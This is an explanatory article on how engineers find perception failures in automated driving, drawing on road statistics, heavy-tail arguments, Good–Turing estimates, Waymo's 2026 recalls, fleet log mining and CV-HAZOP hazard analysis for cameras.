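# Laboratory and on-road testing for finding perception failures in automated driving

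## Perception failures and the places to test for them

An automated driving system is a combination of sensors, computers and software that does some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Engineers grade these systems from Level 1, which helps a driver with either steering or speed, to Level 5, which drives anywhere without a driver. The driver must watch the road up to Level 2, and the system takes over that task from Level 3 upwards. At every level the vehicle depends on perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the data, and neural networks interpret most of it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of adjustable numbers to examples.

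A failure mode is a perception mistake that recurs whenever the same circumstances do. Engineers can usually work on a failure mode once they know of it, but discovering unexpected ones is harder. They look for these on public roads, on closed tracks, in laboratories and in simulation.

### One pedestrian, from lens to brake

A man 1.8 metres tall steps off the kerb 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Light from him passes through the windscreen and the camera lens, where dirt, raindrops or glare can degrade the image. The image sensor measures the light that reaches each pixel during the exposure. At night it needs either a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, or more amplification, which adds noise. An image processor then reconstructs colours, evens out brightness and suppresses noise, which may blend a dark coat into a dark road.

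The neural network takes the finished image and outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software discards the boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, estimates distance and speed, and often merges them with radar or lidar measurements to produce a world model. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the typical world model as a list of objects, one for each road user or other movable thing around the vehicle. The planning software, which decides when to brake, gets its information about these objects only from that list.

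A missed detection leaves a pedestrian off the system's list of detected objects. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a report on track tests by an American road-safety institute, suggests that reflective clothing can cause one. Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi vis clothing* reports that researchers sent a dummy in various outfits across the path of three 2023 car models at 25 mph (40 km/h), with no road lighting and then with two levels of crosswalk lighting. Two of the three models hit the dummy in most runs. Some systems did worse with reflective strips than with plain black clothing, as carsales' *Big problem with hi vis revealed* notes. These tests scored the behaviour of whole cars, so they don't show which part of the system failed. Not every system has this weakness. In tests by the motoring organisation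 AAA, which AASHTO Journal reported in *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Overall night-time avoidance in AAA's tests rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025.

A false detection adds a nonexistent object to the list of detected objects. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes, putting the car at risk of being hit from behind.

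The third kind of error is a wrong distance. Suppose the software infers distance from apparent height, which is one of several methods. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person *H* metres tall at a distance of *d* metres appears 1,000 × *H* / *d* pixels tall, so the man, who is 1.8 metres tall and 45 metres away, fills 40 pixels. If his dark shoes blend into the asphalt and the network draws a box only 36 pixels tall, the software calculates that he is 50 metres away. At 50 km/h, the planning software then assumes 3.6 seconds to impact instead of 3.2.

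### Scoring a detection

To identify perception errors, testers need the ground truth, which is the correct description of a scene. For example, they can tell that a reading of 50 metres is wrong only if they know the true figure is 45. How easily they can get the ground truth depends heavily on where they test. ISO points out that a complete ground truth exists only in simulation, because every observer in the real world has an incomplete and possibly mistaken view. On the road, testers therefore need a second, better set of instruments observing the same scene, or people who label the recorded images by hand. These labels also contain errors, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is.

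The usual score for a bounding box is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the network's box and the true box overlap divided by the total area they cover. Say the true box around the man is 16 pixels wide and 40 tall, an area of 640. The network draws a box of the same size 4 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 12 × 40 = 480, the combined area is 640 + 640 − 480 = 800, and the IoU is 480 / 800 = 0.6. Testers who set the pass mark at 0.5, a common choice, would count this as a correct detection.

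The box that was 4 pixels too short scores far better, with an IoU of 576 / 640 = 0.9, because it lies wholly inside the true box. Yet it misplaces the man by 5 metres, while the sideways shift misplaces him by 18 centimetres. A high IoU shows that two rectangles agree in the image, but it is weak evidence about anything the brakes depend on. Abrecht and colleagues object more broadly that averaging such scores over a test set gives every object equal weight, although near objects usually matter more for safety, and that a set made up mostly of ordinary scenes can leave rare failures uncovered.

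### Why a network has no specification to test against

Testers check conventional software against a written specification of what the program must do. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising pedestrians. A rule that pedestrians have two legs and an upright posture fails on a wheelchair user, and a pixel-level rule would have to cover every coat, pose, background and angle of light. Hoss and colleagues report that ISO 26262, the older car-safety standard on malfunctioning electronics, assumes engineers can specify all functionality, whereas the only full specification of perception is the set of images used to train it. Perception testing is therefore incomplete in general.

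Abrecht and colleagues, at the car supplier Bosch, observe that neural networks are attractive because engineers can use them for problems that they cannot specify. The training images, the network's architecture and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) only partly determine how a network behaves. Two networks can perform equally well overall and still fail on quite different things, so a maker who retrains a network cannot assume that the old list of failures still applies.

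A network can also give different answers for nearly identical images. Its score for "pedestrian" combines contributions from a huge number of pixels using weights learned in training, so changes too slight to notice in any one pixel can add up to a different score. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to make the network miss a pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues call this sensitivity brittleness, and cite an experiment in which pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey caused a network to label the monkey a person. In video, brittleness makes detections flicker on and off between frames that look alike to a human viewer, which makes objects harder to track. Passing a test on one image therefore guarantees little about similar images, so testers need many small variations of each scene.

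### Hazards that arise without a fault

In these examples, the car fails to brake even though the camera works and the software runs as programmed. ISO 21448 deals with hazards of this kind, while ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO describes a sequence that begins with a triggering condition, a circumstance in the scene or the sensor that sets off a failure. The condition activates a weakness in a component, which then gives a wrong output that may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. Harm follows only if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

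A perception error does not always lead to incorrect driving. Abrecht and colleagues describe a road sign that requires drivers to stop but was absent from a network's training data. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, the car still behaves correctly despite the error.

Whether a failure counts against a system depends on the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the maker intends it to drive. A corner case is a rare or unusual situation, or a combination of ordinary ones, that perception may handle badly, such as a cyclist pushing a bicycle across a wet road into low sun. Corner cases and triggering conditions overlap, but many unusual scenes cause no trouble, and everyday objects such as reflective vests can cause a great deal.

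ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet along two lines, with the area numbers as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) give them in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

"Known" here means known to the developers. For a maker who had never tested with reflective clothing, the night-time pedestrian in a vest was in Area 3. A test that exposes the failure moves the scenario to Area 2, and a successful repair moves it to Area 1. The standard is meant to reduce the risk in both hazardous areas. Developers have already identified the scenarios in Area 2, but they still have to find those in Area 3, which is the purpose of searching for perception failures.

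For that area, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods, among other methods, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). The reason is that the designer of a laboratory test must first think of its ingredients, or write a program that combines them, while situations in real traffic occur without anyone designing them.

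### Five places to test

Test settings differ mainly in how much of the chain from scene to brake is real. On a public road, the whole chain is real. On a closed track, called a proving ground, engineers stage the scene with dummies and guided vehicles. In a camera-in-the-loop rig, the real camera films a screen or projection. Direct data injection bypasses the lens and sensor and feeds synthetic or recorded data into the real processing unit. In pure software simulation, an ordinary computer replaces the processing unit as well.

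| Setting | Realism | Control | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public road | Complete | Little beyond route and time | Very low | High, above all per rare event |
| Proving ground | Real car, light and weather; sparse surroundings | Good over actors, none over weather | Moderate | High per scenario |
| Camera-in-the-loop | Real lens and sensor; the display limits brightness and depth | High | High if alignment holds | Rig first, then low per case |
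| Direct data injection | Real processing unit; the rest depends on the recording or sensor model | High | Very high | Low per case |
| Pure software simulation | Depends wholly on the models | Nearly complete | Highest | Lowest per case |

More realistic test facilities generally cost more, according to the survey *Simulation to Reality* (2025). Proving grounds are one exception, since Betschinske and colleagues note that they are expensive but offer a much simpler environment than the road. Their advantage is that engineers can stage rare events on demand, provided they can control every actor precisely. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021), by contrast, calls public-road driving necessary but inefficient at covering rare events.

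Simulation lets engineers reproduce a failure safely as often as they like, but *Mind the Gap!* (2021) reports that most simulators lack photorealism, which is a serious defect when testing a camera network. Hoss and colleagues hold that real-world tests remain pivotal because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) presents in-the-loop rigs as the step between simulation and the real vehicle. The term "hardware-in-the-loop" has no settled meaning. *Mind the Gap!* applies it to driving a physical car, while the 2021 survey reserves it for simulation with some physical hardware attached.

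A second distinction, between open-loop and closed-loop testing, applies across the table. In open-loop testing, engineers feed fixed data to the system and score its outputs. The man crosses the road in the same way whatever the network outputs, so engineers can use one recording to compare many versions of the software. In closed-loop testing, the outputs steer the vehicle and so change what the camera films next. Only a closed loop can show whether missing the man in five frames leads to a collision or only to later braking. A plain recording allows only open-loop tests because it doesn't include what the camera would have filmed if the car had slowed down.

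Replaying recorded drives is common in the industry. Betschinske and colleagues accept it for checking software changes if engineers have validated the replay. Using a new camera or moving the old one invalidates the comparison.

UN News (2026) reports that new international rules for automated driving require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

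### Finding a failure, counting it, and demonstrating safety

One reproducible instance is enough to establish a failure, so testers should pick the hardest cases available. Results from such cases don't measure how often the network would fail in ordinary driving. If a rig runs 10,000 difficult scenes and the network fails on 400, the 4 percent failure rate depends at least as much on the choice of scenes as on the network.

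The frequency of a perception failure depends on how often the triggering condition occurs in traffic and how often the system fails when it does. Betschinske and colleagues describe this decomposition, which ISO 21448 includes in an annex. In a hypothetical example, a car that meets a pedestrian in reflective clothing at night once every 2,000 kilometres and misses one in 50 will miss one every 100,000 kilometres on average. A laboratory can help estimate the failure rate if its scenes resemble those on the road, but the frequency of the triggering condition has to come from observing traffic. The uncertainties of the two estimates add up, so if each holds with 97.5 percent confidence, their product holds with at least 95 percent confidence.

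A demonstration of safety concerns the total risk from all failures, including undiscovered ones. It starts from an acceptance criterion, which is a tolerable rate of harm. In an example from Betschinske and colleagues, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The tester uses that rate to calculate how far the system must be driven, then drives that distance. In the strictest version, a single unjustified braking fails the test, and the full distance must be driven again after engineers modify the system. For highly automated vehicles, the distances become impractical, so Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of shortening them, including replay and scenario-based testing. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but they found substantial gaps in every approach and none that could fully replace driving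 on the road.

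## What road miles can show and what they leave unseen

Driving on public roads produces a failure rate, which is the number of crashes or mistakes divided by the distance driven, and a list of failure modes, which are the circumstances in which they happened. A long drive can measure the rate accurately and still leave nearly all the failure modes undiscovered, because many rare ones can add up to the same rate as a few common ones. If the event is rare enough, even measuring the rate takes a very long drive.

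### How far a fleet must drive to measure a rate

Deaths matter most but are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

The easiest case is a fleet that has no fatal crash at all. Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. If every mile is an independent trial, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which for a very small *F* is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*). A fleet as dangerous as human drivers could have a clean record by luck, but the longer the record, the less plausible luck becomes. By the usual convention, statisticians rule it out once the chance falls to 5 percent. Setting e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05 gives

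*n* = −ln(0.05) / *F* = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles,

or about 440 million kilometres. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death on the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

A clean record only puts an upper limit on the rate. Estimating the rate itself requires enough accidents that chance doesn't dominate the count. A count of *x* random events has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96 × √*x*, or 1.96 / √*x* as a share of the count. A 20 percent margin therefore requires (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, the hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take them 400 years.

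Suppose the automated cars really are better, with a death rate 20 percent below the human one. After about 5 billion miles, a fleet with exactly the expected number of deaths would just pass a significance test. But the actual number varies by chance and comes out above the expected one about half the time, so a test of that length would miss the improvement as often as it found it. For an 80 percent chance of finding it, Kalra and Paddock use the formula

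*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *a*))²,

where *h* is the human death rate per mile and *a* is the automated one. The value 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent and 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. The answer is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are far harder to prove, and an improvement of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

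Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the distances shrink:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

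Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic. They treat the rate for human drivers as a known constant, although the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also assume that the automated car stays the same throughout the test, but its makers will want to change it whenever the test reveals a fault.

### What 271 million driverless miles have shown

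By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes, which was too little data to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. The project has since become the robotaxi company Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That comes to about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 182 crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within about 15 percent, and the gap between the two rates is many times larger than that. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where human drivers would have had about 58.

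Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistical test on fatal crashes alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would only now be approaching the 275-million-mile minimum. Driving 11.3 billion miles would take more than 50 years at the pace Waymo gave in an earlier update, over 4 million miles a week.

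The injury comparison has weak points, most of which Waymo lists itself. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo raises them to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. It adjusts for where in each city its cars drive but can't adjust for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The comparison also pools data from every software release since the service began, so a release that was worse than average could go unnoticed for some time.

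An independent study by the road-safety institute IIHS found a smaller effect in the same direction. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so their percentages shouldn't match exactly. Together they are strong evidence that the service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets.

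That is evidence about a whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations, and it is much weaker evidence about perception. The crash count omits a case where a car overlooks a pedestrian who then steps back, but includes one where another driver hits the car from behind at a red light. It also doesn't show whether the 182 injury crashes stem from a handful of recurring weaknesses or from 182 separate ones.

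### The same rate from 100 failures or 100,000

The difference matters because engineers repair kinds of failure, and the value of each repair depends on the failures it prevents. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on self-driving safety, illustrates this with two imaginary test programmes. He uses "surprise" to mean an unsafe situation that the developers didn't foresee. In both programmes, the car drives a billion miles and meets a surprise once every million miles on average.

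Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each kind occurs once per 100 million miles. Over a billion miles, each kind turns up about ten times. The chance that a given kind never turns up is e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, so engineers will almost certainly meet all 100, and if they can fix every one, they have solved the problem.

If there are instead 100,000 kinds of surprise and each occurs once per 100 billion miles, the car still meets a surprise every million miles, because there are a thousand times as many kinds and each is a thousand times rarer. But over a billion miles, each kind has only about a 1 percent chance of occurring. The engineers find and fix about 995 kinds, but 99 percent of the risk remains. The average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

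| After a billion miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises the car has met | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that turned up at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds that turned up exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Share of the risk that repairs remove | Nearly all | About 1 percent |

Both programmes record about 1,000 surprises, so nobody could tell them apart by their failure rates. They differ in how much driving it takes to improve the car. To cut the rate of surprises to a tenth, engineers have to find and repair 90 percent of the kinds of surprise. That takes about 230 million miles if there are 100 kinds, and 230 billion if there are 100,000.

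Real traffic presumably produces a mixture of common and rare surprises. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 fairly common kinds and half from 50,000 very rare ones. Over the first billion miles, engineers remove the common kinds, and the distance between surprises doubles from 1 million miles to about 2.02 million. The second billion miles raise it only to 2.04 million. A developer who judged by the early progress would greatly overestimate what later testing can achieve. Koopman calls this limit a testing ceiling and attributes it to a heavy tail, a distribution in which very many rare events together make up a large share of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety.

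The arithmetic is sound, but Koopman chose the numbers to illustrate a possibility. The 2018 slide that introduces the heavy tail has a question mark in its title. Eight years later, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman is more confident and argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. That is an experienced observer's judgement, not a measurement of the tail. Koopman adds that developers only need to catch enough edge cases for the residual risk, the risk from whatever they haven't found, to be acceptable.

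### Estimating the unseen share from repeats

Engineers can get some idea of how many kinds of surprise they haven't found by checking how often surprises repeat. If only 100 kinds exist, nearly every surprise late in the programme will be a repeat, whereas if 100,000 exist, nearly every one will be new.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this into a number. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine-learning systems in general. Let *n* be the number of encounters so far, and let *f*₁ be the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. The chance that the next encounter will be of a kind that has never turned up is then approximately

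*f*₁ / *n*.

This works because removing one encounter from the records leaves its kind unseen only if that kind turned up exactly once. Such encounters make up *f*₁ / *n* of the total, so the next encounter should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

In Koopman's programme with 100 kinds, each kind turns up about ten times, and the expected number that turn up exactly once (*f*₁) is 0.05. Dividing this by the 1,000 encounters gives an estimate close to 0. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 turn up exactly once, so the estimate is 990 / 1,000 = 0.99. This matches the true figure, because all kinds are equally likely and 99 percent of them have yet to appear. Dividing *f*₁ by the miles instead of the encounters gives the rate of surprises that engineers have had no chance to repair, which is 990 per billion miles with 100,000 kinds.

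A tester can estimate how much is missing from the catalogue without knowing how many kinds there are, but the estimate depends on assumptions that often don't hold in driving.

The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If ten robotaxis pass the same badly marked roadworks in one evening, they produce ten encounters but only about one independent piece of evidence. Counting all ten makes the surprise look common and the unseen share look small. Moving into a new city also changes the distribution. A tester with an estimate near 0 in Phoenix may have met nearly everything that happens there, but that estimate does not apply to Boston in February. Koopman gives examples of local knowledge that a car may lack, such as knowing that residents use parking chairs to reserve a space in the street, and expects more cities to bring more surprises.

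Software updates can make earlier road records out of date even when the traffic stays the same, because retraining can change which failures the car has. A developer who restarts the count after every release will rarely collect enough encounters for a useful estimate. Keeping the old count assumes that the releases share most of their weaknesses, which may be a fair approximation after a small change but a poor one after a new sensor or network design.

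The estimate also covers only surprises that somebody noticed. If a network misses a pedestrian on the far pavement and no incident follows, the error may never be recorded.

Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as one kind, and that choice affects how well covered the data appear. Pal and colleagues show this with recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorted by activity alone, 1,533 short recordings fell into 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. With the finer sorting, a larger share of the same recordings fell into thinly covered kinds. Broad categories can therefore hide gaps, so a figure for gaps based on them is at best a lower limit. Pal and colleagues tested their method on motion and hospital data, not on driving, but the same problem is more severe for road scenes.

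### Ordinary things in unusual combinations

A surprise can consist entirely of familiar objects. Koopman describes a person standing with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training images includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on the relationship between them.

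Each added factor multiplies the number of possible combinations of conditions. Whether a camera network recognises a pedestrian depends partly on clothing, posture, distance, background, street lighting, the position of the sun, rain, the road surface, dirt on the lens and anything partly hiding the person. If each of these ten factors has five levels, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. An eleventh factor with five levels would bring the total to about 49 million.

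This multiplication can itself produce a heavy tail. Suppose that each of ten factors is at its most awkward level in 5 percent of encounters, independently of the others. Five particular factors are all at that level in one encounter in 3.2 million. But there are 252 ways to pick five factors out of ten, so at least five coincide about once in 16,000 encounters. A car would therefore meet very awkward scenes fairly often but hardly ever meet the same one twice.

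The count of 9.8 million overstates the problem in some respects. Some combinations are impossible, and some factors go together, as rain and wet roads do. More importantly, a network may respond the same way to thousands of combinations, so a single weakness may explain failures in all of them. Pal and colleagues therefore distinguish the full number of states from a smaller, effective number. Nobody knows the effective number for a given perception network in advance. Testers have ways to select a manageable set of combinations, but these are of little use on a public road, where they can't arrange the scene.

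Engineers can't control conditions on public roads, so they may wait weeks for low sun on a wet road and still have no cyclist ahead when it comes. This also makes failures harder to explain. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk in the rain, the cause could be the coat, the dusk, the rain or only the combination of all three. To find out, engineers would have to change one factor at a time and keep the rest constant.

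Checking a repair is slow for the same reason. If a surprise used to occur once per 100 million miles, then by Kalra and Paddock's formula a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a recurrence to show with 95 percent confidence that it has become rarer. That is more than Waymo's total driverless mileage as of June 2026. In practice, engineers check repairs on recordings, in simulation or on a test track, and assume the results will hold on the road.

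### Flooded lanes and closed freeways

Waymo's recalls in 2026 illustrate the kinds of defects a company can still find after its large fleet has been driving for years. To recall robotaxis, a company files a defect report with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, and then changes the software or restricts where the cars go.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, which narrowed the operational design domain but did not fix the fault.

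The flood recall is better evidence of the value of road testing than of a gap in perception, because the perception system detected the water but the car failed to respond properly. A laboratory test that scored only the network's output might have counted that detection as a success.

The construction-zone recall may involve planning failures as well as perception failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 incidents. On 11 and 19 April, a total of six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes. The report attributes the Bay Area incidents to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. Failing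 to recognise a closure sign is a perception failure that a laboratory could test for, but driving between cones to avoid another hazard may be a planning failure.

Thirteen incidents in under six weeks differ sharply from Koopman's programme with 100,000 kinds of surprise, in which the same surprise almost never recurs. This failure was common, and it appeared soon after the cars began to meet the conditions for it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* notes that Waymo had expanded its freeway driving only the year before. Its enormous mileage on city streets had given little warning of the problem, and there was still little evidence for the newly added part of its operational design domain.

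Later events fit Koopman's argument better. Waymo began returning its driverless cars to the freeways on 25 June and had installed new software on them by 29 June. In early November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The state regulator said these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

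Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Police officers and obstructed views are both common, but here the two combined at the wrong moment and led to a collision.

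The freeway incidents may have returned because "construction zone" is a single kind of failure and the repair didn't work. Or the label may cover many kinds, such as unlit signs, rolling police blocks and gaps between cones, and Waymo repaired the ones it had met and then ran into others. The Good–Turing estimate can't show which reading is right, because its value depends on the reading used. If all 13 incidents in the June recall are of one kind, no kind appeared exactly once and the estimate is 0. If the incidents on each date are a separate kind, only the kind seen on 11 April appeared exactly once, and the estimate is 1/13, or 0.08. If each date also counts as only one encounter, because cars that meet the same roadworks aren't independent, then all three encounters are of different kinds and the estimate is 1. Thirteen incidents from one recall aren't a random sample of Waymo's failures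 anyway, but the range from 0 to 1 shows that the formula is of little use without a defensible way to sort failures into kinds.

Both readings weigh against a plan that relies only on driving and fixing. Koopman's arithmetic generously assumes that engineers fix every surprise they meet. Koopman now doubts this, because retraining sometimes fails to remove a known fault, as with the stopped school buses that Waymo cars continued to pass. However, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, and the recalls do not negate its record on injury crashes. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still keep failing in new ways.

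### What large fleets can find in their logs

Events that are rare per mile can still be frequent for the companies with the largest fleets. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions one-in-a-million events that its cars deal with every week. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet meets an event that occurs once per million miles about four times a week, and one that occurs once per 100 million miles about twice a year. That is often enough to work through the more common events in a heavy tail, but the fleet would meet a given event that occurs once per 100 billion miles only about once in 480 years.

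Ordinary customers' cars cover far greater distances. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, according to its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). If each drives 30 miles a day, together they cover 240 million miles daily, and something that happens once per 100 million miles happens to them more than twice a day. Over a year they drive almost 88 billion miles, and about 58 percent of Koopman's 100,000 kinds would occur at least once. Such a fleet drives a billion miles in about four days, which makes it the best answer to the billion-mile example.

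Engineers still have to find an event after a camera has captured it. A car may upload only short extracts of its drive, so a person or a program has to pick out the few seconds that matter. In most of these cars a person is driving, so the log records what that person did, and engineers have to run the perception network on the recording to find out what it would have missed. They also need the ground truth, which nobody has prepared for an unexpected scene. One example may be too few to diagnose a weakness or correct it through training, and only about 0.2 percent of the 100,000 kinds of event would occur five or more times in a year.

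Mobileye describes an automated tool, Meteor, meant to avoid these difficulties. It starts from a recorded failure and generates a hypothesis about the cause, such as the network giving too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. It then searches millions of hours of driving for matching scenes and checks whether the network also performs poorly on those. If so, the scenes become training material. The company looks for repeatable weaknesses rather than combinations so rare that they will hardly ever recur. It considers more data necessary but not sufficient, because most driving is routine.

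Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to review the millions of miles its cars drive each week and pick out undesirable behaviour for engineers to examine. The Critic catches perception errors that affect how the car drives, but it is less likely to catch those that happen to have no effect, such as when the network overlooks a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. It may also share some of the driving software's blind spots if it learned from the same kind of data. Waymo describes the Critic's purpose but gives no figures on how many failures it misses.

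Searching for similar scenes changes Koopman's calculation, which assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own repair. Suppose the 100,000 kinds form 2,000 families of 50, and that meeting one member lets engineers repair the whole family. A billion miles would then reveal about 39 percent of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise to 1.65 million miles instead of 1.01 million. With 100 families of 1,000, the result would be the same as with only 100 kinds, and a billion miles would reveal nearly all of them. How heavy the tail is in practice therefore depends on how far each repair generalises. Using tools such as Meteor is a bet that repairs generalise widely, but the freeway incidents in November are a reason for caution.

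To learn how widely a fix works, engineers need many variations on the scene that caused the failure, but logs may contain only a handful. A second Mobileye tool, Genario, generates synthetic versions of the scene with different weather, light and obstacle positions. Waymo also accepts that it cannot find every edge case on the road, and uses closed-loop simulation to look for some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them.

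## Listing hazards and turning them into test conditions

In a laboratory, engineers choose every test condition, including the light, the weather, the objects and the state of the camera. They can find some conditions worth testing in road logs, but only ones that a car has already met. To find others, they can work through the chain from light source to algorithm, list what could go wrong at each point, and turn each hazard into a condition that the test rig can vary.

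### Guide words for a camera

Engineers in the process industries have listed the hazards in their plants since the 1970s with a technique called hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). A team divides the plant into parts, lists the parameters of each part, such as flow or pressure, and combines every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For each combination, such as "more pressure", the team discusses what could cause it and what would follow.

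Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the technique to computer vision. They treat vision as a flow of information and count anything that loses information as a hazard. Light sources emit light, a medium such as air or fog carries it, objects reflect or block it, an observer (the camera) turns it into data, and an algorithm interprets the data. Splitting the camera into optics and electronics, and treating interactions between objects separately, gave them seven locations with 52 parameters in all. They used the seven standard guide words and added ten for space and time, such as "close" and "faster". Here are six of their entries, with a road example added to each:

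| Location and parameter | Guide word | Hazard | Road example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Overexposed objects | Low sun |
| Object, texture | No | No reliable points to match between two images | Side of a plain white lorry |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | Algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one | Glass shopfront |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Algorithm confuses similar objects | Row of bollards |
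| Camera optics, aperture | Where else | Algorithm takes a reflection inside the lens for an object | Ghost image from a street lamp |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | Loss of detail in dark areas | Entering a tunnel |

The 17 guide words and 52 parameters make 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each location and then compared results. Some combinations meant nothing to any of them, and others had several meanings. After a year, they had 947 entries.

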